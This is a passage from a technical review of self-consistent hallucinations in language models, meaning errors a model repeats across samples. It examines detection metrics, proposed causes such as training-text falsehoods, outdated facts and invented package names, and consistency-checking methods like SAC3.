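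| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy has the largest drop, but much of the drop follows from how Tan's group defined these errors. The group selected errors whose samples did not vary, so their entropy should be zero, the lowest possible value. Such an error can at best tie with a right answer whose entropy is also zero, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. If 92 per cent of the right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.92 / 2, or 0.46. By this reasoning the AUROC could never exceed 0.5, yet two of the eight values were 0.52 and 0.54. One possible reason is that the entropy was calculated from ten samples, while the definition used fifteen.

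The definition does not explain the losses of self-judgement and the probes in this way, because neither method uses how much the samples differ. It partly explains the loss for token probability. An answer that appears in all fifteen samples will usually have high token probabilities, although the model can also spread its probability over several wordings of the same answer.

Even when trained on labelled examples of self-consistent errors, the probes were worse at distinguishing these errors from right answers than at distinguishing inconsistent errors from right answers. The model's internal state therefore seems to contain less evidence of self-consistent errors, or evidence that is harder for a small network to detect. An average AUROC of 0.81 is still far better than guessing. Tan and colleagues improved on it by adding a second model's internal states, but even the basic probe needs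 labelled answers, and a person who has only a chatbot's text cannot use it.

### Why the check helps less as models improve

Suppose a model makes 20 errors per 100 answers, 6 of them self-consistent, and a better model makes 10 errors, also with 6 self-consistent. Assume the check works as well as it can, flagging every inconsistent error and no right answers.

| | Weaker model | Better model |
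|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers | 20 | 10 |
| Self-consistent errors | 6 | 6 |
| Errors the check catches | 14 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| Errors among answers that pass | 6 of 86 (7.0%) | 6 of 96 (6.3%) |

The check catches 70 per cent of the weaker model's errors but only 40 per cent of the better model's. Discarding the answers it flags lowers the error rate from 20 to 7 per cent for the weaker model and from 10 to 6.3 per cent for the better one. A reader is still slightly better off with the better model, but the check contributes much less. If it also flagged five right answers in each case, it would catch nearly three errors for every false alarm with the weaker model and fewer than one with the better model.

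Published scores should fall for the same reason. AUROC averages over the wrong answers in a test, so if the right answers stay the same, the overall score is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = (share of errors that vary × AUROC on those errors) + (share that are self-consistent × AUROC on those errors)

With semantic entropy's averages of 0.88 and 0.46, the weaker model gives 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.46, or 0.75. The better model gives 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.46, or 0.63. The same detector does worse on the better model because it can find a smaller share of that model's errors.

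*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared three models on 500 TriviaQA questions and found a drop of about this size. Llama-3-8B answered 59 per cent correctly, and the best consistency method had an AUROC of 0.81. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 80 and 83 per cent correctly, and the best AUROC was about 0.65 for both. Repeated errors may not fully explain the drop, because separate models acting as judges also did worse on the stronger models. The grading could also have contributed. It marked an answer wrong unless the reference answer appeared in it word for word, so some correct answers phrased differently would count as errors, and these would make up a larger share of the recorded errors for models that make fewer real ones.

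### Crossing agreement with token confidence

Chauhan classifies errors by which detectors could find them. The scheme, named DECK after the initials of its four types, sorts errors by whether the samples agree and whether the model gave its tokens high probabilities.

| | Samples vary | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

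A consistency check should help detect Drift and Confabulation errors, and token probabilities should help detect Knotted and Confabulation errors. Chauhan expects only a judge to help with Entrenched errors, and only if its training differs enough from the tested model's. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more broadly, in a sense that would also include Drift. Knotted errors can arise when a model divides its probability among many wordings of one wrong answer.

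*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often token probabilities help when the samples agree. Across seven datasets, the share of hallucinated responses whose samples all had one meaning, and therefore zero semantic entropy, ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, to 99 per cent on a set of financial summaries. On every dataset except SQuAD, where questions refer to a given passage, token-level uncertainty was still typically higher for these responses than for correct ones. However, on those six datasets, 21 to 56 per cent of these responses were less uncertain than the median correct response. Token probabilities can therefore help detect some of the errors that repeated sampling misses, but a large share remains undetected by either method.

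The difference between 39 and 99 per cent also shows how much the result depends on the task. A model that summarises a document works from the same text for every sample, so it may misread that text the same way each time. An ambiguous question leaves more room for samples to differ. A share measured on trivia questions therefore can't be applied to summaries.

### The test on unanswerable questions

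Chauhan used fifteen detectors to rate the same three models' responses to 500 questions from SelfAware, a dataset that includes questions with no known answer. Six compared five samples drawn at temperature 1, five used token probabilities, and four used a language model as judge. Nearly all scored close to or below 0.5.

| Model | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC | Detectors below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
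| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.59 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.53 | 13 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.53 | 11 of 15 |

Chauhan concludes that every method based on a model's output fails when the model confidently repeats an invented answer to a question it cannot answer. This is nearly true by definition for agreement and token probability. It is less obvious for a judge model, which might detect that a question has no answer even if it has no more information about the subject than the first model.

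The grading method weakens the conclusion. A program counted a response as correct if it contained one of a fixed set of phrases, such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", and as a fabrication otherwise. It would therefore count a response as a fabrication if it explained in other words why the question had no answer, and as correct if it began with "I'm not sure" and then invented an answer. The program graded only 7 to 12 per cent of the responses as correct, or 36 to 60 out of 500 for each model.

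The AUROCs therefore measure how well a detector separates responses that contain such phrases from responses that don't. A model might consistently decline one question and consistently fabricate an answer to another, and its samples would agree in both cases. If it declined in words that were not on the list, the program would count a sensible response as a confident fabrication. Someone would have to read the responses to find out how often the detectors missed real fabrications.

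There is also little evidence that GPT-4o and Gemini repeated their answers. Chauhan sorted each model's responses into the four types using the consistency method with the highest AUROC for that model. For these two models it was exact match, which counts two answers as the same only if their text is identical. Every response scored 0 because no wordings matched, but the rule for setting the cut-off still classed all 500 responses as "samples agree". Chauhan reports about 72 per cent of GPT-4o's responses and 71 per cent of Gemini's as Entrenched, but these figures reflect the cut-off and the token probabilities and don't measure repetition.

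The 62 per cent figure for Llama-3-8B is better supported because its method checked whether the samples contradicted each other, but samples that don't contradict each other may still not give the same answer. The percentages also include both right and wrong responses. On questions about well-known people and things, many answers are correct, so a high share of "Entrenched" responses is partly a sign that the model knows the answers.

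Chauhan also trained a simple probe on Llama-3-8B's internal states. It scored 0.43 on the last layer and 0.63 on an earlier one, so some signal may exist inside the model. However, this test used the same phrase-based grading.

### Changing the prompt instead of drawing again

Repeated sampling tests whether an answer stays the same across random choices of tokens. An answer may also change when someone rewords the question or rearranges the prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) use the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where prompts that give a model nearly the same overall accuracy lead to different answers on individual questions.

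The researchers use two measures of how a model's choices vary across prompts. Ambiguity is the share of questions in a test on which at least two prompts produce different choices. Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice on a single question. If 18 of 20 prompts lead to option A and 2 lead to option B, the self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. The researchers call a question "prompt-agnostic" if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, so this question would qualify even though a tenth of the prompts change the answer.

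The researchers tested 16 open models, from GPT-J-6B, released in 2021, to Llama 3 8B, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability instead of having it write free text. This required no random sampling, so any variation in the answers came from the prompt. They shuffled the example questions at the start of the prompt for TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and the answer options for Med-HALT, a medical test.

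One Med-HALT question asks for a treatment for a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B changed its answer when the order of the options changed. The post-trained version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chose tetracycline every time, although that drug carries known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question might reveal the first model's uncertainty, but it would make the second model's answer look more reliable.

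Accuracy and ambiguity together give a minimum for the share of questions on which a model makes the same wrong choice under every prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct made the same choice under every prompt on 69 per cent of the Med-HALT questions. Its average accuracy was 35 per cent, so it was right every time on at most 35 per cent of them. It therefore made the same wrong choice every time on at least 34 per cent. The table gives this minimum for two models on two benchmarks.

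| Model and benchmark | Average accuracy | Ambiguity | Same wrong choice under every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, Med-HALT | 35% | 61% | at least 5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Med-HALT | 35% | 31% | at least 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 33% | 22% | at least 45% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 39% | 17% | at least 44% |

The two models are equally accurate on Med-HALT, but a check that shuffled the options would expose many more of the Llama 2 model's errors. The difference between the benchmarks is harder to interpret. Ganesh and colleagues plausibly attribute the repeated errors on TruthfulQA to its focus on misconceptions, but the type of prompt change may account for part of the gap, since moving the answer options probably affects a model's answers more than reordering the examples does.

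On Med-HALT, post-training lowered ambiguity from 48 to 31 per cent for Llama 3 8B but raised it for both sizes of Llama 2.

To find out what detectors respond to, the researchers then calculated each detector's average score for each model's right and wrong answers, and tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. They did the same for questions whose answers were stable when the prompt changed and questions whose answers were not. Four detectors and three benchmarks gave twelve tests of each kind. The difference between stable and unstable answers was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in eleven of the twelve tests, while the difference between right and wrong answers was significant in six.

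Ganesh and colleagues conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. The contrast is clear, but six significant results out of twelve are more than a detector unrelated to correctness would produce. The test also compares averages, so it does not show how well a detector separates individual answers, as an AUROC would. None of the four detectors draws repeated samples. Even the one called SelfCheck, after SelfCheckGPT, asks the model whether its chosen answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as its score. The result therefore applies most directly to confidence scores, although a check that compares samples also measures consistency by design.

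Models that answer more consistently may also repeat more of their mistakes. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on a catalogue of clinician-confirmed medical errors, presenting each clinical situation in several forms. After accounting for medical knowledge, models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more likely to reproduce a known error. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict whether the model would make mistakes on it, so consistency may not show which answers are wrong.

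### Measurements on newer models

Most of these experiments use old or small models, but two studies include stronger ones. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave several models, including GPT-5, questions from the entrance test for American law schools and drew five answers to each question. On a set of 1,037 questions, the leading models gave the same answer all five times for 89 to 95 per cent, and small models did so for 35 to 45 per cent. When a leading model was wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Replacing GPT-5's first answer with the majority answer of the five corrected only 18 of the 1,037 answers.

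Five samples are a fairly weak test of repetition, and multiple-choice questions make matching answers more likely. Still, small models varied far more on the same test with the same number of samples, so the format alone does not explain the high agreement.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report the most detailed measurements on strong models in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions, 200 from each of four datasets. Three datasets contain multiple-choice questions from professional exams, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculations from financial tables. Other models wrote and checked variants of each question, using up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing, translating, shuffling the options and adding irrelevant text, with three variants of each kind.

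Each observation pairs a question with one kind of change. The researchers scored how closely the answers to the original question and its three variants agreed, from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as high consistency. Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were wrong, and 60 per cent of those had high consistency.

| Dataset | Wrong observations | With high consistency | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 (investment analysis) | 515 | 248 | 48% |
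| CFA Level 2 (harder, several steps) | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT (market analysis) | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (free-form calculation) | 327 | 271 | 83% |

The share was highest on FinQA, which has no answer options for a model to favour, so multiple choice alone doesn't explain the repetition in these models. A faulty reference answer would again make a repeated correct answer look like a repeated error, so part of the total may come from mistakes in the datasets.

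Agreement was still useful. About 34 per cent of the low-consistency observations were wrong, compared with 5.8 per cent of the high-consistency ones. Keeping only the high-consistency observations would retain 90 per cent of the total and reduce the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. As in the example with ten errors, this filtering makes the remaining answers more reliable but leaves most of the errors in place.

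Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7 per cent of the high-consistency errors were identical in all three variants, which would be 47 per cent of all errors. But their results at different cut-offs imply that 96 per cent of the high-consistency errors, or 58 per cent of all errors, had a perfect score of 1, which is supposed to mean identical answers. The two measures must treat some answers differently. A reasonable reading is that about half of all errors were the same every time.

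Most of the variants changed the question, so this figure is not the share of errors that would survive plain resampling. One kind of change reversed the question's meaning, so the right answer should have changed too. The 23,170 observations are also far from independent. Each of the 800 questions appears about 29 times on average, so one question that a model always gets wrong can add dozens of errors to the total.

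None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 can't extend the trend that Tan and colleagues found, because the questions, the prompts and the definition of a repeated error all differ. Tan and colleagues' exact method would not work on GPT-6 Astra, because users can't set its temperature. Anyone with access to the model and a set of questions with reliable answers could still draw fifteen answers to each question at the default temperature and count how often all fifteen give the same wrong answer.

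## Why a model gives the same wrong answer every time

Counting repeated errors does not show what causes them, because the samples look the same whatever the cause. But the cause affects which checks are likely to work. Rewording the prompt may expose an error that comes from its wording, but is unlikely to expose a falsehood the model learned from thousands of web pages. Researchers have proposed several explanations for repeated errors, and experiments support some much better than others.

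### Falsehoods in the training text

If most of what people write about a subject is wrong, next-word training rewards a model for giving the same wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. Its 817 questions are designed to produce these answers and cover subjects including health, law and superstition.

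One question in the benchmark is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, a larger one that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest that you would have seven years of bad luck. The last answer counts as false because the benchmark's standard is literal truth, regardless of tradition.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and put them to the largest GPT-3 several times at temperatures above zero. They dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them. This filter kept any question that GPT-3 sometimes got wrong, so it did not select for errors that the model repeated every time. The main test also took only one answer per question, at temperature zero. The best model avoided false statements on 58 per cent of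 the questions, and a person with internet access did so on 94 per cent.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. Larger models may learn the training text more thoroughly, including its falsehoods, which would explain this trend. The scoring may exaggerate the trend, because an evasive answer such as "No comment" counts as truthful and the smaller models gave less informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow evasive answers.

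Strange wording could also have confused the models. To test this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The larger open GPT-Neo/J models were also less truthful than the smaller ones, although this model family played no part in selecting the questions.

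These results make the explanation plausible, but it remains an inference. The experiments varied the questions and the models but not the training text, so they do not show that removing a falsehood from the text would remove the error. The models also date from 2021 or earlier. Ganesh and colleagues later showed that errors on TruthfulQA can be stable, but their test does not show why.

Common misconceptions may explain only a minority of the errors a model repeats on ordinary factual questions. If they explained most of them, models trained on similar web text should share those errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This is not a clean test, because the Llama model is five times larger and may have learned many of the right answers.

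### Facts that have changed

A model can also learn something true that later becomes false. A model trained on text from before September 2022 would name Elizabeth II as the British monarch in nearly every sample. Her death on 8 September 2022 made that answer wrong but did not change the model's probabilities, so the samples would still agree just as strongly.

Such errors can occur because a model's training has an end date. It is much less clear how many repeated errors arise this way, and the closest experiment tests something slightly different. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) studied models that write computer code. Programmers often build on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public repository, and models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. The researchers compared questions about topics and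 packages that were popular in 2023 with questions about older ones.

All 16 models invented more package names on the recent topics, at a rate about 10 per cent higher on average. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the rest of the discussion and its summary are consistent with this result. It shows that models make more errors about new subjects, but not that they repeat old answers, because a model that has never seen a new package has no outdated answer to repeat and may invent a different name each time.

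A direct test would use questions that a model answered the same way in every sample, and correctly according to its training text. The questions would be split by whether the correct answer has changed since that text was written. One could then count how often the model still gives the old answer in every sample, and check whether telling it today's date makes the samples vary.

Changed facts may also account for some of the faulty reference answers that inflate counts of repeated errors, since TriviaQA dates from 2017.

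### A stronger association

Sometimes a model has learned the right answer, but part of the question points more strongly to a wrong one. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model has to choose between the musicians Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question describes someone who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue and the second rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model's training text links Clapton more strongly to the record label, and that this link outweighs the word "not".

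They describe the competition in terms of "keys", which are hidden associations that each lead to one answer. The question activates the keys to different degrees, and the odds of the right answer depend on two ratios:

P(right answer) / P(wrong answer) ∝ (frequency of right key / frequency of wrong key) × (P(question | right key) / P(question | wrong key))

The first ratio compares how common the two associations are in the training text, and the second compares how well the question fits each one. Suppose the wrong association is nine times as common, but the question fits the right one three times as well. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, which appears in 75 per cent of samples. For it to appear in 99 per cent, the odds would have to be 99 to 1. The mechanism can therefore explain why a wrong answer is the most common one, but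 a nearly unanimous error needs either a very large imbalance between the associations or something else, such as post-training, that concentrates the model's probability on one answer.

The formula assumes that the model's associations mirror the frequencies in its training text, so Tong and colleagues tested the formula's predictions separately. They used ScientistQA, a set of questions in which a model chooses between two scientists. They neutralised one keyword at a time, such as the name of an award, by replacing the numbers that represent it inside the model with an average over all words. This shifted the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities per token by an average of 0.45 when the model had been wrong and 0.50 when it had been right. Single keywords therefore have a strong influence on wrong answers, and about as strong an influence on right ones.

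The researchers then asked the model to describe each scientist freely. Even when a keyword applied to both candidates, the model mentioned it more often for one of them, by 34 percentage points on questions it got wrong and 32 on those it got right. Strong associations therefore accompany both right and wrong answers, and an error occurs only when one association outweighs the rest of the question. Consistent with this, pairs of keywords favoured opposite answers somewhat more often in wrong responses (19.3 per cent of pairs) than in right ones (13.7 per cent).

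Neither result shows that the training text creates the preference. To test this, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people and gave three existing models extra training on facts about them. Some facts applied to both people in a pair, and a "dose" from 0 to 1 set how unevenly the text linked one of these shared facts to the two people. The table shows how far the model's preference then moved towards the person the text had favoured.

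| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

Because the researchers controlled the text, this is experimental evidence that the frequency of an association changes which answer a model prefers. But the effect varied ninefold between models, and the extra training changed only the last four layers of each. The researchers also measured a shift in preference, not how often a model gave the same wrong answer in every sample.

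Other results from the same study suggest that these errors do repeat. On ScientistQA questions whose underlying facts Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could demonstrably recall, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 and SelfCheckGPT 0.59. The samples for wrong answers therefore varied little more than those for right ones. Tong and colleagues propose changing keywords as a better way to detect such errors.

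Competing associations are probably a less important cause on simpler questions. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by testing the model's recall of the relevant facts and sampling repeated answers. They attributed 57 per cent of errors on the known-fact part of ScientistQA to a distracting context. On TriviaQA, they attributed 11 per cent to a distracting context and 48 per cent to "wrong knowledge", meaning a fixed false association in the model. That category could include widespread falsehoods and outdated facts. The sorting rules differed between the two datasets, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

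### Prompts that lead a model away from what it knows

A model may answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when other text comes first, even if that text is unrelated. To study these errors, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, first checked that the model knew the answer. They asked each question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at 0.5, with three worked examples before the question each time. They kept only the questions that the model always answered correctly.

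Next they put a short introduction before the question. In one version, a child asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. In another, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions, and "Bob will try his best". This second version, which also contains spelling mistakes, is more likely than the first to encourage a wrong answer, since a model that continues the story plausibly might have Bob answer incorrectly.

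The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy over ten samples. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold, whereas none would have if certainty perfectly predicted correctness.

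These percentages refer only to errors on questions the model had already answered correctly six times. With the child's introduction, for example, the base version of Mistral-7B gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones on TriviaQA. About 20 per cent of those errors, or roughly 138 of the 19,607 answers, exceeded the threshold for token probability. Across all the models and settings, the introductions produced errors on about 2 to 20 per cent of the known questions.

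In one case, Mistral-7B-Instruct correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but when the question followed a child's introduction, it named the author, J.K. Rowling. It gave the first token of the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, and the semantic entropy was practically zero. Repeated samples with the same introduction would therefore agree on the wrong answer.

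Some of the recorded errors may be correct answers, since two of the six examples printed in the paper look correct. One question asked for the measure of the number of different species in an area. The model answered "species richness", which is the right term, but the reference answer was "biodiversity". Another question asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The reference answer was June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, and the model answered Molly Parker, who played the part in the 2018 remake. The researchers removed many doubtful cases, but these examples suggest that the reported share of confident errors is somewhat too high.

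Besides the introduction, the test also changed the number of worked examples, from three in the knowledge check to one in the later prompt, so part of the effect may come from having fewer examples. A model can also pass the check without reliably giving the right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 0.8 at the temperature used, all five samples will contain it about a third of the time.

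A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), addresses some of these concerns. It added more natural prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to answer accurately, and human annotators confirmed that these read as neutral. The models still made errors on 3 to 14 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly six times. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

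To test whether the models held the missing knowledge, the researchers used steering. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal states on right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of it to the model's internal states as it answered. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should mainly help where the model has already learned the answer. It corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the errors on known questions and 5 to 7 per cent of those on questions the model had failed all six times. This supports the researchers' distinction between the two kinds of question, although most errors on the supposedly known questions remained.

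In the follow-up, certainty was above the threshold for 9 to 43 per cent of the errors on known questions, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The table gives the figures for the two versions of Mistral-7B.

| Measure of certainty | Questions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| First-token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
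| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

Both studies conclude that instruction tuning makes certainty a worse guide to correctness, which fits the loss of calibration seen after other kinds of post-training. About 20 per cent of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20 per cent of the tuned model's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. The results in the table are less uniform because each model has its own threshold, which may be higher for a model that is more confident about everything. The share of confident errors rose after tuning on both sets of questions when certainty was measured by semantic entropy, the measure closest to a consistency check.

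Some confident errors would occur by chance even if certainty usually fell when a model was wrong. To test this explanation, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced confident errors after both introductions by the number that did after at least one. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 28 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size. If each introduction produced 100 confident errors, about 44 questions would be on both lists, compared with about 10 by chance. The overlap was above chance for every model, and the *HACK* study found the same with its more natural prompts.

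The test shows that confident errors are not random, but not that they are a separate kind of error. The least certain errors also overlapped more than chance would predict, by 23 per cent for the same model and questions. A simpler reading is that a model tends to be sure of its answers to some questions and unsure about others, whichever introduction it receives. The test also checked only whether the model got the same questions wrong, not whether it gave the same wrong answers.

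These experiments show that changing the prompt can make a model confidently give a wrong answer even when it can also give the right one. They provide less evidence about how often such an answer would appear in every sample. They also don't explain why a particular introduction leads to a particular mistake, though the competition between associations that Tong and colleagues describe could be part of the reason.

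### Inventions that repeat

Self-consistency checks rely on a model's wrong guesses varying from sample to sample. Guessed birthdays do vary, because a name gives almost no clue to a date of birth, but a model that invents a software package often gives it the same name across samples.

Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the packages each sample required against lists from the two main public repositories. Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 19.7 per cent were for packages that did not exist. The rate was about 5 per cent for commercial models and 22 per cent for open ones.

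The researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times to see whether the same name would recur. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5, CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek 6.7B.

| How often the invented name came back in ten queries | Share of names |
|---|---|
| Every time | 43% |
| One to nine times | 18% |
| Never | 39% |

If every invented name had a probability of 0.5, only about one in a thousand would come back every time, and about one in a thousand would never come back. Both groups are large in the table, which indicates that the models gave some names very high probabilities and others very low ones. A consistency check could flag the names that never came back, but it would pass the 43 per cent that came back every time.

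Another test is to remove the randomness. If inventions came from unlucky draws, a model that always chose its most probable token would rarely produce them. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tried this with eight models writing Python. Under ordinary settings, an average of 24.7 per cent of the packages they recommended did not exist. Without random sampling, the figure fell only to 19.3 per cent, which implies that most of the invented names were probable continuations.

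A model that lacks a particular fact may still assign a high probability to one wrong answer, so it can give that answer repeatedly. Package names, for example, usually describe what a package does and follow familiar patterns. Willison's blog post *1st April 2024* (2024) describes how Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and recorded the invented packages that recurred. One was "huggingface-cli", a plausible name for a command-line tool from the company Hugging Face, but the real package had a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name, and it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated programs may account for some of these, but an attacker could have used the name to spread malicious code.

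A well-calibrated model can still repeat the same invented answer. Suppose that 95 out of 100 tools have a package named after the tool with "-cli" at the end, and a model has learned this pattern but not the exceptions. It could give every such name a probability of 0.95 and be right 95 per cent of the time. For each of the five exceptions, there would be a 60 per cent chance that ten samples all gave the same nonexistent package. A calibrated model's guesses must vary when nothing favours one answer over another, as with birthdays, but they can repeat when a usually reliable pattern favours one.

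Newer models also invent some of the same package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the package study on five models and found 104 names that all five invented. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026). In the original study, though, 81 per cent of the distinct invented names came from only one model. Common naming patterns or web pages that mention the wrong package could explain the shared names. The overlap between models does not show how often each model repeats a name when asked again.

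Spracklen and colleagues also asked models whether each name was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek judged more than 75 per cent of the names from their own code correctly, while CodeLlama called most names valid. Those three models thus had some information about which names were real but did not always use it when writing code. The test did not separate names that recurred every time from those that never did, so it is unclear whether the models could recognise the invented names they repeated most consistently.

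The experiments clearly show that a model can give the same invented answer repeatedly. That naming patterns explain this is an inference, since none of these studies changed the patterns in a model's training text to see whether the invented answers changed too.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the causes of self-consistent errors need more study. They suggest that common misconceptions in the training text or biases from supervised training may be responsible. They call for controlled experiments but do not design any.

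One such experiment could extend Tong and colleagues' method. Researchers would invent several thousand people, decide which facts about them are true, and write training text in which only one feature differs between groups. Because the people are fictional, the model could learn about them only from that text.

| Training text about the invented people | Cause under test |
|---|---|
| A set share of the documents, from none to all, gives a false birthplace | Repeated falsehoods |
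| Every document names a person's employer, but the answer key gives a later one | Changed facts |
| The documents give the right answer but link a clue in the question more often to someone else | Competing associations |
| The documents leave out a person's job, but nearly everyone else from the same town is a baker | Inventions based on a pattern |

The researchers would train several copies of one base model on this text and then post-train half of them on unrelated material. They would ask each copy about every person, both plainly and after an introduction such as the child's, to test the effect of the prompt. For each question they would draw fifteen samples and count the wrong answers that appeared in all fifteen. They would also ask about people for whom the text gave no useful clues, to measure how often a model repeats a pure guess.

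The results could distinguish between the two causes that Tan and colleagues suggest. If 90 per cent of the documents give the same false birthplace and the base model is calibrated to them, it should give that birthplace in about 90 per cent of samples at temperature 1. All fifteen samples would then agree on it for about 21 per cent of these people. If the post-trained copies gave the false birthplace in all fifteen samples for nearly everyone in the group, the error would have come from the false text, but post-training would be the reason a consistency check could not detect it.

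A short round of extra training would be feasible, but a model may store facts learned that way differently from facts learned throughout its original training. A stronger version would include the invented people in the training text from the start, which would require training each copy from scratch.

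## Checks that look beyond repeated answers to one question

Drawing more samples of the same question can't expose an error that a model makes every time, and comparing the samples more cleverly doesn't help much. Suppose a model's samples all agree for 90 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and a random wrong answer is paired with a random right one. In 54 per cent of pairs, only the wrong answer varies across samples, so the check ranks the pair correctly. In 36 per cent, neither answer varies, and the tie counts as half. In 4 per cent, only the right answer varies, so the ranking is wrong. In the other 6 per cent, both vary, and a perfect comparison might rank them all correctly. Any score that depends only on how much the samples differ can therefore have an AUROC of at most 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.06, or 0.78.

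To improve on comparing repeated answers to one question, a check needs information those answers don't provide. It can get this by changing the question, asking a second model, or examining the original model's internal calculations.

### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of repeated error, which can overlap. A question-level error is one the model makes with a particular wording but not when the question is reworded. A model-level error is one that a different model doesn't make when asked the same question.

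Their main example is the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The model they tested answered no in all three samples, but 3691 is prime. Two samples gave 7 and 13 as factors, and the other gave 7 and 19. When asked "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", the same model correctly answered yes.

SAC3 looks for such contradictions in three stages. First, the model rewords the original question in ten ways, checks each version against the original, and discards any whose meaning has changed. Next, the model answers the reworded questions, and a second model answers both the original and the reworded ones. Finally, the model judges whether each new question-answer pair means the same as the original pair. The comparison has to include the questions because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

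Each part of the score is the share of new pairs that do not match the original:

total score = rewording score + λ × (second model's score on the original question + second model's score on the reworded questions)

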